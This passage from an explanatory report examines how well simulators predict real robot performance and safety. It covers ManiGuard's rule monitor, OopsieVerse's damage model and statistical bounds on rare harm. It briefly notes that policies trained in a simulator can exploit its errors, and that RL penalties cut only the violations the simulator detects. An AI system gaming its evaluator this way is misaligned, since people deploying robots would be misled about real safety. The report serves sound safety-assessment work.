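The correlation between simulated and real results depends on the simulator, the family of policies and the set of tasks, so a high correlation in one paper does not validate the simulator in general. With the same simulator and policies, r was 0.94 for opening a drawer and 0.27 for closing it. In the 10,000-trial study, the difference between simulated and real success also varied greatly from task to task. With the same simulated arm, a change of colour affected Octo-Base much more than RT-1-X. With the same policies and real trials, three simulators gave three different rankings for most kinds of change.

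Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap for a specific policy. Two policies can rely on different features of the same image, so an error in how the simulator draws shadows might severely degrade one policy's performance without affecting the other's. A new version of a policy may likewise rely on features that the old version ignored.

The policies in these validation studies learned mainly from real data, and their simulated scores were often too low because the simulator was unfamiliar to them. A policy trained and tested in the same simulator may have learned to exploit that simulator's errors, in which case its simulated score is likely to be too high, as the scores in the 10,000-trial study generally were. Li and colleagues note that earlier researchers found this kind of exploitation in navigation policies. A high correlation between simulated and real scores for policies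 trained on real data is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can predict the real performance of policies trained in it. Testing in a different simulator might expose some of the exploitation, but not if both simulators simplify contact in the same way.

### Are periodic checks against real trials enough?

A developer might accept all of this and reply that routine checks would solve the problem. The developer would test every version of the policy in the simulator, run some real trials every month or so, and keep trusting the simulator as long as the results match.

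This is a reasonable plan for choosing between versions, and with AutoEval it takes much less human work. One robot arm completed about 850 test episodes in 24 hours and needed human help three times. The real scores were also fairly stable. Success rates for two policies on three tasks changed by no more than 6 percentage points when the researchers repeated the tests two months later. However, after about eight hours of continuous work the arm's motors overheated and its scores fell, so the researchers now give it a 20-minute break every six hours.

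AutoEval's tests are simple, however. They record only success or failure, don't vary the lighting or clutter in a controlled way, and haven't been used on mobile robots. Resetting a whole kitchen after each attempt would be much harder than returning an aubergine to a basket.

A small set of real trials can also miss a large drop in performance. Suppose the simulator gives a new version a success rate of 90%, but the true rate is 75%. The developer runs 20 real trials and investigates if fewer than 16 succeed. If the true rate were 90%, this rule would raise a false alarm only about 4% of the time. But it would miss the drop to 75% about 41% of the time. Those 20 trials would also have to cover every task, object and room that the simulated score is supposed to describe.

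Selection makes this worse, because a developer who simulates many versions and keeps the highest scorer will tend to keep one whose simulated score is too high. Suppose twenty versions all have a true success rate of 60%, and the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The winner's simulated score would average about 79%. Earlier checks on versions chosen without looking at their simulated scores would not have revealed an error this large, so the developer has to run new real trials on the winner.

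A better use of real trials is to correct the simulator instead of merely checking it. Sedlacek and colleagues mention SureSim, a method that combines a few real tests with many simulated ones. In the simplest version of this idea, the developer runs n pairs of real and simulated rollouts from matching starting positions, plus a large number of simulated rollouts, and calculates

estimated real success = average simulated success + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs.

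The second term removes the simulator's average error, provided that the pairs are a random sample of the situations that matter. How much this helps depends on how often the simulator gets individual attempts right, even if its average score is exactly right. With a true success rate of 70%, 50 real trials alone give a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. If the real and simulated outcomes differ in 10% of pairs, equally often in each direction, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 points. If they differ in 40% of pairs, the standard error rises to about 8.9 points, and the developer would get a more precise estimate from the real trials alone.

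The correction also stops being valid when the policy, the tasks or the simulator changes, even if the developer measured it recently. Developers should therefore repeat the check after each such change, rather than on a fixed schedule. If engineers retrain the table-clearing policy on Tuesday, last week's comparison applies only to the old version. They may still use the simulator to choose which of Tuesday's versions to test on a real arm, but a claim about how often the chosen version works in kitchens requires real trials of that version.

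## Does simulation measure harm as well as it measures success?

The comparisons of simulated and real scores so far have measured task completion. A safety case also has to estimate how often the robot will break something or hurt someone, and there is much less evidence about whether simulators can predict that. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research up to April 2026 and found a shortage of safety benchmarks for robots that handle objects. Its suggestions for future work include gathering evidence about how safety transfers from simulation to reality.

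*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since directly compared simulated and real results. The simulator predicted success well, but its violation rates had almost no relationship to the real ones.

### How a monitor checks a safety rule

ManiGuard has 200 simulated household tasks in six groups, such as taking an object from a crowded table or closing a jar before carrying it. Each task has an original version and four variations, which recolour the main object, reword the instruction, move the objects or change the room. This makes 1,000 scenarios. Each task's safety rule stays the same in all five versions.

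For the jar, the rule is that it must stay on the table until its lid is closed, and must never fall to the floor or tip over. In logic, this is

(on(jar, table) **W** closed(jar)) ∧ **G**(¬dropped(jar) ∧ upright(jar)).

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and **G** means "at every step". **W** means "weak until", so the jar must stay on the table until it is closed, or throughout if it is never closed. An ordinary "until" would also require the robot to close the jar eventually, so a robot that did nothing would break the rule.

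Software converts the rule into a small state machine. The first part of the jar rule needs three states: "open and on the table", "closed", and "violated". At every step, the simulator reports whether the jar is on the table and whether it is closed, and the machine updates its state. If the robot lifts the open jar, the machine moves to "violated" and stays there. The monitor never interrupts the rollout, so the robot can still put the jar down, close it and carry it to the goal, in which case the rollout counts as both a success and a violation.

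The monitor needs no human or AI judge, but its results depend on thresholds. A jar counts as upright until it tilts by more than 30 degrees, and most objects on the crowded table can tilt by up to 45 degrees. A liquid counts as spilled only once the container has lost more than 15% of it.

### Unsafe successes and safety through inaction

Peng, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs (π0, π0.5, SmolVLA and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6) on simulated demonstrations that completed the task without breaking a rule. They also tested the first three models without this fine-tuning. In total, they ran more than 23,000 simulated rollouts, including some smaller experiments.

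On the original tasks, 6% to 21% of successful rollouts broke a safety rule, depending on the fine-tuned policy. Most of the successes were on the crowded-table tasks (Clutter), where the monitor recorded no violations for any policy. Without Clutter, the share calculated from the published counts rises to 20% for π0.5, 52% for π0, 76% for GR00T and 92% for SmolVLA, which had only 13 successes left.

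The models without fine-tuning seemed fairly safe, with no violation in 78% to 83% of rollouts. But they completed at most 1.8% of the tasks, and half to four-fifths of their safe rollouts were ones in which the robot never touched a relevant object. The researchers therefore split the violation rate into two factors:

violation rate = P(robot touches a task object) × P(violation, given that it does).

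| Model | Touched a task object | Violations when it did | Violations overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, not fine-tuned | 41.3% | 54.0% | 22.3% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 83.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% |
| π0, not fine-tuned | 56.3% | 29.6% | 16.7% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 95.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| SmolVLA, not fine-tuned | 33.0% | 51.2% | 16.8% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 88.7% | 42.1% | 37.3% |

Fine-tuning made all three models less likely to break a rule once they touched something. The overall violation rate still rose for π0 and SmolVLA, because they touched things much more often. A developer who looked only at that rate would correctly conclude that fine-tuning had made these two models more dangerous per attempt, but would miss that they handle objects more safely than before.

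### The same policies on a real arm

For the real-world comparison, the researchers chose the three strongest fine-tuned policies and two tasks. The tasks were a Clutter task and a shortened Cabinet task in which the robot only had to open a drawer and keep its path clear. They built one physical scene for each task to resemble the simulated one.

In both simulation and reality, each policy attempted each task 30 times in the original set-up and 30 times in changed conditions, half of these with a recoloured object and half with the objects moved. With three policies and two tasks, this makes twelve comparisons between simulated and real rollouts. The table gives the number of rollouts with each result, simulated first and real second. "Safe success" means the robot completed the task without a violation.

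| Task and conditions | Policy | Success | Safe success | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original | π0.5 | 24 / 26 | 24 / 26 | 0 / 0 |
| | π0 | 23 / 20 | 23 / 20 | 0 / 0 |
| | GR00T | 10 / 4 | 10 / 2 | 0 / 4 |
| Clutter, changed | π0.5 | 18 / 27 | 18 / 13 | 0 / 17 |
| | π0 | 15 / 18 | 15 / 8 | 0 / 20 |
| | GR00T | 8 / 4 | 8 / 0 | 0 / 16 |
| Cabinet, original | π0.5 | 13 / 16 | 12 / 16 | 6 / 4 |
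| | π0 | 9 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 9 / 4 |
| | GR00T | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 12 / 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | π0.5 | 8 / 5 | 7 / 5 | 4 / 19 |
| | π0 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 14 |
| | GR00T | 1 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 9 / 4 |
| **Total of 360** | | **131 / 134** | **127 / 102** | **46 / 123** |

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success, 0.88 for safe success and 0.09 for violations. The overall success rate in simulation nearly matched the rate on the real arm (36% compared with 37%), but the overall violation rate was much lower in simulation (13% compared with 34%).

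Nearly all of this difference comes from the changed conditions. In the original set-up, policies broke a rule in 15% of simulated rollouts and 18% of real ones. In changed conditions, the simulated rate fell to 11% while the real rate rose to 50%. (These figures are calculated from the published counts.) This is a serious problem for using simulation to show that a policy will be safe on related tasks, because related tasks are changed conditions by definition.

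Success was slightly higher on the real arm (33%) than in simulation (28%), which suggests that the real changes were not harder than the simulated ones.

### Which policy is safer?

Peng, Wang and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. "Safer" here refers to safe success, and the simulator ranked the three policies correctly on that measure in all four settings. Its orderings by violation rate held in only two of six cases.

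Safe success is a useful measure because a robot can't score well on it by doing nothing. But in simulation, 127 of the 131 successes were safe, so ranking policies by safe success is almost the same as ranking them by success alone. By contrast, 32 of the 134 successes on the real arm broke a rule.

All six cases come from Cabinet, because the simulator recorded no Clutter violations and so couldn't rank the policies there. In the original set-up, it correctly ranked GR00T as less safe than π0 and π0.5. It also ranked π0 as less safe than π0.5, but the two tied on the real arm. In changed conditions, it ranked all three pairs backwards, with π0.5 as the safest policy and GR00T as the least safe. On the real arm, π0.5 broke the rule 19 times and GR00T 4 times.

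GR00T may also have broken few rules because it did little. In 25 of its 30 attempts it neither completed the task nor broke a rule, which could happen if it rarely reached the objects.

### Could small samples explain the 0.09?

Twelve pairs of numbers are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval around the violation correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate positive relationship is possible. The same calculation for success gives about 0.7 to 0.98, so violations seem to be harder to predict. Both intervals are too narrow, because they treat the twelve comparisons as independent when they involve only three policies and two physical scenes.

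Each rate also comes from only 30 rollouts, but the resulting sampling noise would weaken a correlation only slightly. If the true simulated and real violation rates were perfectly correlated, the measured correlation would still average about 0.89, given how widely the rates vary across the twelve comparisons.

The narrow range of simulated violation rates is a better objection. Half of them are zero, and on Cabinet they range only from 4 to 12 violations in 30 rollouts. Most of that variation could be chance, so two correct orderings out of six is weak evidence by itself. On Cabinet alone, a perfect underlying relationship would produce a measured correlation of only about 0.54, but the measured correlation was 0.02.

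None of this explains the difference on Clutter, where the simulator recorded no violations in 180 matched rollouts and the real arm had 57. In the main experiments, seven policies ran 5,775 Clutter rollouts in simulation without a violation, and the robot touched a task object in about 4,000 of them.

Part of the Clutter result may come from how the researchers measured violations. The automatic monitor requires the simulator's internal data, so a human operator judged the real rollouts. The operator might count a cup rocking by 40 degrees as a violation when the monitor would not. The real scenes also only roughly matched the simulated ones, and the simulator has a grasping-assistance setting that would make drops rarer if switched on. The researchers describe the comparison as an initial study. A better one would track the real objects and apply the same thresholds to them.

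Violations may also be harder to predict than success for a physical reason. A robot can take many slightly different paths and still pick up the right cup, so small errors in the simulator often don't affect success. Whether it knocks over the glass next to the cup can depend on a centimetre of clearance and on how the glass slides or tips when touched. Simulators are least accurate at modelling this kind of contact.

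These policies learned by copying demonstrations, so the study applies to simulated testing but not directly to RL. RL could make the problem worse. If the reward penalizes violations, training will reduce the violations that the simulator detects but not those it misses. The simulated violation rate would then fall further than the real one.

### Simulating damage

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, measure damage instead of checking rules. Each object in their simulated homes starts with a "health" of 100, as does the robot, and loses some whenever it suffers mechanical, heat or water damage. Mechanical damage at each step is

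d = Λ × max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − E, 0).

F∥ is the contact force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, which is large in a collision. F⊥ is the remaining contact force, which is large when the robot squeezes something. α and β set the object's sensitivity to each force. E is the load the object can take without damage, and Λ sets how fast damage builds up beyond E. An egg, for example, has a low E and a high Λ.

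They tested an off-the-shelf version of GR00T on eight of these tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but in only 4% without damaging anything. It turned on a stove in 88% of attempts, and did so safely in 8%. It moved food from a counter to a microwave in 20% of attempts, and all of these successes were safe. But average health on this task was only 29, so the failed attempts must have caused a lot of damage, which a count of unsafe successes would miss.

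They also used the damage signal in RL by subtracting it from the reward:

reward = task reward − w × (mechanical + heat + water damage),

where w sets how much damage matters. A policy trained from scratch to put down a plate completed the task safely more than 80% of the time, compared with almost never when it trained on the task reward alone. On another task, moving a cup of water, fine-tuning with the penalty raised safe success from 20% to 100%. But these tests used the same damage model as the training, so they can't show whether the model is right.

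The hardware test is better evidence, although it didn't include any of the RL policies. Balaji and colleagues trained two sets of policies on simulated demonstrations. For one set, they removed every demonstration in which an object lost more than 5 points of health. Each set then made ten real attempts at each of two tasks, putting a cereal box on a shelf and pouring water near a laptop. The policies trained on the filtered demonstrations behaved unsafely in 15% of attempts, compared with 75% for the others. Completion rates were similar, at 75% for the filtered set and 70% for the other.

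Even with 20 attempts each, that difference is too large to be chance. A rough damage model can therefore help make a real robot safer. But this doesn't show that simulated damage rates match real ones, because the researchers didn't compare the two. They couldn't measure an object's health on hardware, so they looked for visible damage, spills and unsafe contact.

### What these simulators leave out

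In OopsieVerse, only objects and the robot can be damaged, and none of ManiGuard's rules mentions a person or an animal. A policy could therefore have a violation rate of zero in either benchmark without being tested near a child.

The simulator would need both a human figure in the scene and a model of injury. OopsieVerse's formula uses force but not the area over which it acts. A push of 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres of skin exerts a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. The same push exerts 1,000 newtons per square centimetre if it comes through the edge of a broken plate with a contact area of 0.1 square centimetres. Skin and muscle also deform and spread the load, whereas robot simulators usually treat bodies as rigid. The injury threshold would also have to differ between a toddler's finger and an adult's forearm.

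People also react to robots. A child may reach for a cup because the robot is moving it, and an adult who steps back from the arm may trip over a dog. A simulated person who follows a fixed path does neither. To estimate how often these reactions cause injuries, a developer would need a realistic model of how people and pets behave around the robot, including after months of living with it, when they may have stopped paying attention.

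Worn parts are easier to simulate. An engineer can lower the friction of the gripper pads or add slack to a joint and see whether the robot drops more plates. But the engineer has to know how worn the parts in real homes are, and may not think to simulate faults such as a cracked finger or a loose camera mount.

### Finding failures and counting them

Simulation is much better at revealing kinds of failure that also happen on real robots. In ManiGuard's Cabinet task, GR00T sometimes opened the drawer only after knocking over the object in its path, and it did the same on the real arm. In OopsieVerse's real-robot tests, policies trained on unfiltered demonstrations spilled water on the laptop and pushed a fragile bottle over the shelf, which are the kinds of accident its simulated tasks cover.

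*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes how a Google DeepMind team used generated video to search for dangerous behaviour. The team edited hazards into scenes, focusing on cases where the danger only becomes clear once the policy acts. One scene showed a person's hand near a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper touched the hand. When the team recreated its scenarios with real props, it saw the unsafe behaviours that the video model had predicted. Generated video can therefore include people, at least as images, but it doesn't show how hard a gripper presses on a hand.

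Finding a failure like this requires only that it happen once in simulation and then again on hardware. Estimating how often it will happen takes much more. If s stands for a type of situation, such as a hand near the cup that the robot is about to grasp, the rate of harm is

Σₛ P(s) × P(harm | s).

A search for failures deliberately selects dangerous situations, so it doesn't measure P(s), how often each situation occurs. Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 scenes with a hand near the cup, and the gripper touches the hand in 300 of them. The 3% contact rate applies only to those scenes. In a real home, a hand might be that close ten times a day or once a month, which changes the expected number of contacts by a factor of about 300. The simulator's estimate of P(harm | s) can also be far off. On Cabinet in changed conditions, π0.5 broke the rule in 13% of simulated rollouts and 63% of real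 ones.

A failure that appears in simulation is worth investigating even if its simulated frequency is wrong. ManiGuard's monitor records which rule the robot broke and at which step, so an engineer can group thousands of violations by type, recreate each type on a real arm with a dummy hand or a plastic glass, and fix the ones that recur. The absence of a failure in simulation is much weaker evidence. The simulated Clutter results gave engineers no reason to test for toppled or dropped objects, but on the real arm the policies toppled or dropped objects in almost a third of attempts.

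## How much testing would show that harm is rare?

A harmless rollout on a real robot is better evidence than a harmless one in simulation, but a developer needs a great many of them to show that harm is rare. Suppose the table-clearing robot makes 120 real attempts and none causes harm. The measured rate of harm is zero, but the true rate is probably higher. The developer can calculate how high the true rate could be before 120 harmless attempts in a row would be very unlikely.

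### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that one attempt causes harm. If attempts are independent, the probability that n of them in a row are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer looks for the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n independent trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula that also covers tests with failures. With zero failures, it reduces to the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

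For 120 harmless attempts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/120, or 2.5%, on the rate of harm per attempt. At that rate, a robot that does 50 tasks a day would cause harm an average of 1.25 times a day, so the 120 attempts can't rule out harm more than once a day.

The same reasoning works for hours of operation. If events happen at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/T. To show that harm happens at most once per 10,000 hours, the developer needs about 30,000 hours without a harmful event. That is almost three and a half years for one robot working day and night, or a month for a hundred robots working ten hours a day.

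To have a good chance of passing, the robot also has to be much safer than claimed. If it causes harm once per 10,000 hours on average, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 hours without causing harm. If it causes harm once per 100,000 hours, its chance is about 74%. A test planned to allow one harmful event has to last about 47,000 hours.

### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes the trials are independent, and repeated trials in the same place usually aren't. Suppose one home in ten has a glass coffee table, and the robot hits it on every attempt. The true rate of harm across homes is 10%. If the developer runs 30 attempts in each of four homes, there is a 66% chance that none of the four has a glass table. All 120 attempts would then be harmless, and the developer would wrongly report an upper bound of 2.5%. For hazards that depend on the home, the sample size is closer to four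 than to 120, and with four trials the rule's exact form gives an upper bound of 53%.

The policy must also stay the same throughout the test. If engineers retrain it after 20,000 hours without harm, the count starts again, because those hours tested the old policy. With the fleet of a hundred robots, a developer who released a new version every two weeks would never finish testing any version.

Finally, the tests must be a random sample of the robot's real work. If a child reaches across the table in one real attempt out of 200 but never during testing, the clean record is no evidence of how the robot would respond. Test staff may also tidy the room first or avoid tasks that look risky, and either habit makes the record better than it would be in real work.

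### Correcting simulated results with real ones

Running 30,000 hours in a simulator is easy, but if no harm occurs, that only bounds the rate of harm in simulation. SureSim, mentioned earlier, is designed to use simulated results without assuming they are accurate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues describe it in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). They base it on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements. Astronomers, for example, can use it to combine a computer's classifications of many galaxies with human classifications of a few.

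For robots, the prediction is the simulated result. Like the simple formula given earlier, SureSim corrects the average simulated score by adding the average difference between real and simulated results in paired tests. The researchers call this average difference the rectifier.

Badithela and colleagues tested this with about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and placed it where the real object had been. They used more than 2,000 objects from existing collections for the extra simulated tests. Both policies they tested had learned from demonstrations. One was a small network trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested with other objects. The other was π0, fine-tuned on seven objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, giving credit for partial success.

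The correction only helps if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do.

| Policy and test | Mean real score | Correlation of paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, three easier starting positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

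SureSim saved over 25% of the real trials for the small network and over 20% for π0 with four starting positions. When the researchers left out the hardest position, it saved no trials. π0 then succeeded nearly every time, and the simulator couldn't predict its few failures.

That last result is discouraging for safety, because a robot that is fit to use near people will also behave well nearly every time. A simulator that separates hard tasks from easy ones may still fail to predict which of a thousand routine attempts will break a glass.

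SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials if the real and simulated situations come from the same distribution as the robot's future work. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this condition. They treated their 120 objects as a stand-in for the real world and removed simulated objects that had no real counterpart in shape or category.

### How much real testing can simulation save?

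SureSim's estimate always applies the simulator's prediction at full strength. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, adjust the strength to suit the simulator's quality, using an older statistical technique called control variates. Let F be the real result in a situation and G the simulated result in the same situation. With n pairs and k extra simulated tests, the estimate is

average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + β × average of G over the k extra tests.

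The estimate ignores the simulator when β is 0 and is the same kind of estimate as SureSim's when β is 1. For any fixed β, the estimate is right on average because the two terms in G cancel out.

The best β is the one that gives the estimate the lowest variance. When k is very large, the average over the extra tests is almost exact, and only the first term contributes:

variance = [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)] / n.

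This is a quadratic in β with its minimum at β = Cov(F, G) / Var(G). Substituting that value gives

variance = [Var(F) − Cov(F, G)² / Var(G)] / n.

The correlation between F and G is ρ = Cov(F, G) / √[Var(F) Var(G)], so this is the same as

variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(F) / n.

Real tests alone would give a variance of Var(F) / n, and ample simulation reduces this to (1 − ρ²) times that value. If ρ is 0.9, 19% of the variance remains, and 190 paired tests are as informative as 1,000 real tests alone. If ρ is 0.5, 75% remains. If ρ is 0.1, 99% remains, and the developer still needs 990 real tests to match 1,000 without simulation.

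Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, used a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives to help estimate how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. The correlations between simulated and real results were above 0.9, and using the simulator cut the variance of the estimates by 70% to 83%. A shortage of simulated tests limited the benefit. At intersections they had 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations, so even a perfect simulator would have removed only 781/919, or 85%, of the variance.

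Their other robot is more relevant here because it learned its policy by RL in simulation. The robot, which had four legs, had to move at a commanded velocity, and the researchers compared its average error over two seconds in simulation and in reality, using 200 paired tests. The correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. They then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, enough for 145 pairs to match 200 real tests. But training the model took another 50 pairs, so the developer would have saved only about five real tests.

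### Which correlation counts?

In this formula, ρ is the correlation across individual tests of one policy. The correlations that researchers usually report for simulators are across the average scores of several policies, so they can't replace ρ.

Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, both in simulation and in reality. Their simulated and real averages have a correlation of 1. But the 50% policy might fail on one half of the situations in simulation and on an unrelated half in reality. Its paired correlation would then be 0, and simulated tests would not reduce the number of real tests needed. ManiGuard's correlation of 0.09 for violations also compares averages, so a developer can't put it into the formula either.

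A robot's paired simulated and real results can disagree even if the simulator is good. Badithela and colleagues point out that repeated real trials from the same starting position can end differently because of small changes in the lighting or the object's placement. To raise the correlation between simulated and real results, they ran each simulated test from 20 slightly different positions and averaged the outcomes.

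### Why a clean record gets no help

Rare harm causes a further problem for these methods, because a developer has to see some harm to measure ρ. In 120 harmless real attempts, F is zero every time and so its measured variance is also zero. The control-variate formula would then give a harm rate of zero with no uncertainty.

This is an extreme case of a weakness that Badithela and colleagues found in the method. The method's intervals depend on a variance estimated from few pairs, and that estimate can be too low. When they checked the intervals against known answers, the intervals could become less reliable as the number of simulated tests grew.

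No valid method can improve on the rule of three when both the real and the simulated records are clean, unless it assumes something about the simulator. For example, a method might put the rate of harm below 0.1% after 120 harmless real attempts and a million harmless simulated ones. If the robot's true rate were 1% and the simulator couldn't show the harm at all, the same clean records would still occur about 30% of the time, and the method's result would be wrong each time.

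Simulation can help more with measurements that vary from one attempt to the next, such as the smallest distance between the gripper and a person. Luo and colleagues got their best results with measurements of this kind. The developer then has to show separately how the distance relates to injuries. Luo and colleagues also warn that their method estimates averages, so it may miss dangerous behaviour in a small share of situations.

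### A guarantee for new rooms

In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues calculated a guarantee for a robot entering rooms it has never seen. The robot learns by RL to reach a target without hitting anything. One policy steers towards the target, and a backup policy takes over when it predicts that the robot will come too close to an obstacle. Training starts in a wide range of simulated rooms (the "Sim" stage) and continues in rooms that resemble those where the robot will work (the "Lab" stage).

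The guarantee is a PAC-Bayes bound. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the bound holds with a stated high probability. It applies to a distribution of policies instead of a single one. Before each attempt, the robot draws a random number that affects, for example, which way it goes around a table. Let P₀ be the distribution of policies before Lab training, P the distribution afterwards, and N the number of Lab rooms. With probability at least 1 − δ,

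average score in new rooms ≥ average score in Lab rooms − √{ [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N) }.

The KL term measures how much Lab training changed the policies. If they changed a lot to suit the N rooms, their score in those rooms is more likely to be too high, so the bound subtracts a larger penalty. Even if training changed nothing, the penalty with δ = 0.01 would be about 7 percentage points for 1,000 rooms and 19 for 100 rooms. Hsu and colleagues used a slightly tighter version of this formula.

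With 1,000 realistic rooms, Hsu and colleagues could guarantee that at least 70.8% of attempts would be free of collisions. In new simulated rooms, 79.4% of attempts were free of collisions. They then tested a four-legged robot in ten real indoor locations, where 26 of its 30 attempts were. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it allows collisions in up to 29% of attempts. That would make it useless in households with children, which they give as an example of where robots need such certificates.

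The guarantee also assumes that the Lab rooms and the real rooms come from the same distribution. In this study the Lab was a simulator, with realistic furniture layouts and a robot model fitted to the real robot. The mathematics therefore supports generalizing from some simulated rooms to others, but applying the guarantee to real rooms depends on this assumption. A company could come closer to meeting it by using hundreds of real rooms as its Lab, but this would cost far more.

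### A guarantee for new versions

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) addresses the problem that retraining restarts the count. Its method, Dejavu, assumes that a safe policy is already in use. Engineers train a new candidate in simulation. Before the candidate controls the robot, Dejavu uses the old policy's real-world records to estimate how much harm the candidate would cause.

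For example, suppose the old policy passes a glass on the left 80% of the time and on the right 20% of the time. It knocks the glass over in 1% of passes on the left and 10% on the right. The candidate would go each way half the time. Dejavu gives each recorded pass on the left a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each pass on the right a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The candidate's expected rate is then

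0.8 × 0.625 × 1% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 10% = 5.5%,

compared with 2.8% for the old policy. For a sequence of actions, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step.

Dejavu releases the candidate only if an upper confidence bound on its expected cost is below a fixed limit. Engineers define the cost by assigning a number to each unsafe event. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it as new records arrive. To cover an unlimited series of versions, the method divides a total error probability α among the tests. In the simplest scheme, the tests get α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, which add up to α. The probability that any released version ever has an expected cost above the limit is then at most α plus the probability that the first policy was unsafe.

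A bad simulator can't invalidate this guarantee, because the test uses only real records. It just produces worse candidates, which need more data to pass or never pass. But the guarantee has other conditions:

- The cost of each step has a known maximum.
- The weights have a known maximum, so the candidate can't do things that the old policy never does.
- Engineers don't train or choose the candidate using the records that will test it.
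- Attempts are independent, and the environment doesn't change over time.

The limit on weights is hard to meet in long tasks. If the candidate is 10% more likely than the old policy to take each of 100 recorded actions, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. The method also needs the probability of each action, which is hard to compute for flow models such as π0.

Showing that harm is rare takes a very large amount of data. Suppose the weighted cost of an attempt can be anything from 0 to 10, and the limit is one harmful event per 10,000 attempts. At a 5% error level, Tangri and Calliess's formula for the minimum amount of data gives about 600,000 attempts on average, even for a candidate that never causes harm. The rule of three needs 30,000, but the unproven candidate has to make them. Dejavu's advantage is that its data come from the ordinary work of a policy already known to be safe.

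Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simple benchmarks, using one simulation to stand in for the real world and a deliberately optimistic one for training. Its guarantee held in all three, and it earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. Nobody has yet shown that it works for a physical robot with a camera.

### Searching for rare events in simulation

If harm is rare, most simulated rollouts are uneventful too. Rare-event sampling deliberately simulates more of the dangerous situations and then corrects for having done so. The correction is a weight for each test,

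w = how often the situation occurs in normal use / how often it occurs in the tests.

Suppose a hand is near the cup in one scene out of 1,000, and the simulated gripper touches it in 20% of those scenes. The overall rate of contact is one in 5,000. In 10,000 ordinary scenes, the developer would expect two contacts, and the standard error would be about 70% of the rate itself. If half of the tests instead come from scenes with a hand near the cup, the developer would expect about 1,000 contacts, each with a weight of about 0.002. The estimate is still one in 5,000 on average, but its standard error is about 3% of the rate.

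Dietrich and colleagues' method first finds the dangerous situations by training a statistical model to predict where safe behaviour turns into failure, and concentrating new tests near that boundary. It then mixes tests from the dangerous region with ordinary ones, so that no weight can become very large. In one experiment, a car had to brake behind another. Calculations that assumed strong brakes had marked a set of speeds and distances as safe, and the method estimated how often the car would crash within that set if its brakes were weaker.

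They also prove a conservative upper bound on the failure rate. For the 10,000 scenes in the hand example, the 95% bound is about one contact in 500, ten times the estimated rate, because it has to allow for contacts in ordinary scenes that the search may have missed. With a million scenes, the bound falls to about one in 4,600, and simulating that many may well be practical.

But all of these numbers describe the simulator. The weights correct for how the developer chose the tests, not for errors in the physics or in the assumed frequency of each situation. If a real gripper touches the hand in 60% of such scenes instead of 20%, the true rate is three times the estimate, and more simulation will only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by DNV, the assurance company that took part in the research, also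 says that the claim holds only if the simulator reflects the real system well enough and the assumed operating conditions are appropriate.

The search can also miss a kind of harm altogether, as it would have in ManiGuard's Clutter tasks, where the simulator recorded no violations for it to learn from.

### Does a bound for one task cover a related one?

Suppose the developer has completed 30,000 harmless attempts at putting plates in the rack, which gives an upper bound of one harmful event per 10,000 attempts. A family then asks the robot to put the plates in the sink. The bound can't be applied to this new task without further evidence, because it is valid only if the tests are a random sample of the work.

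To extend the bound, the developer needs an assumption about how different the tasks are. One option is to limit the total variation distance D, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two tasks give to any set of possible attempts. Then

rate of harm in the sink task ≤ rate of harm in the rack task + D.

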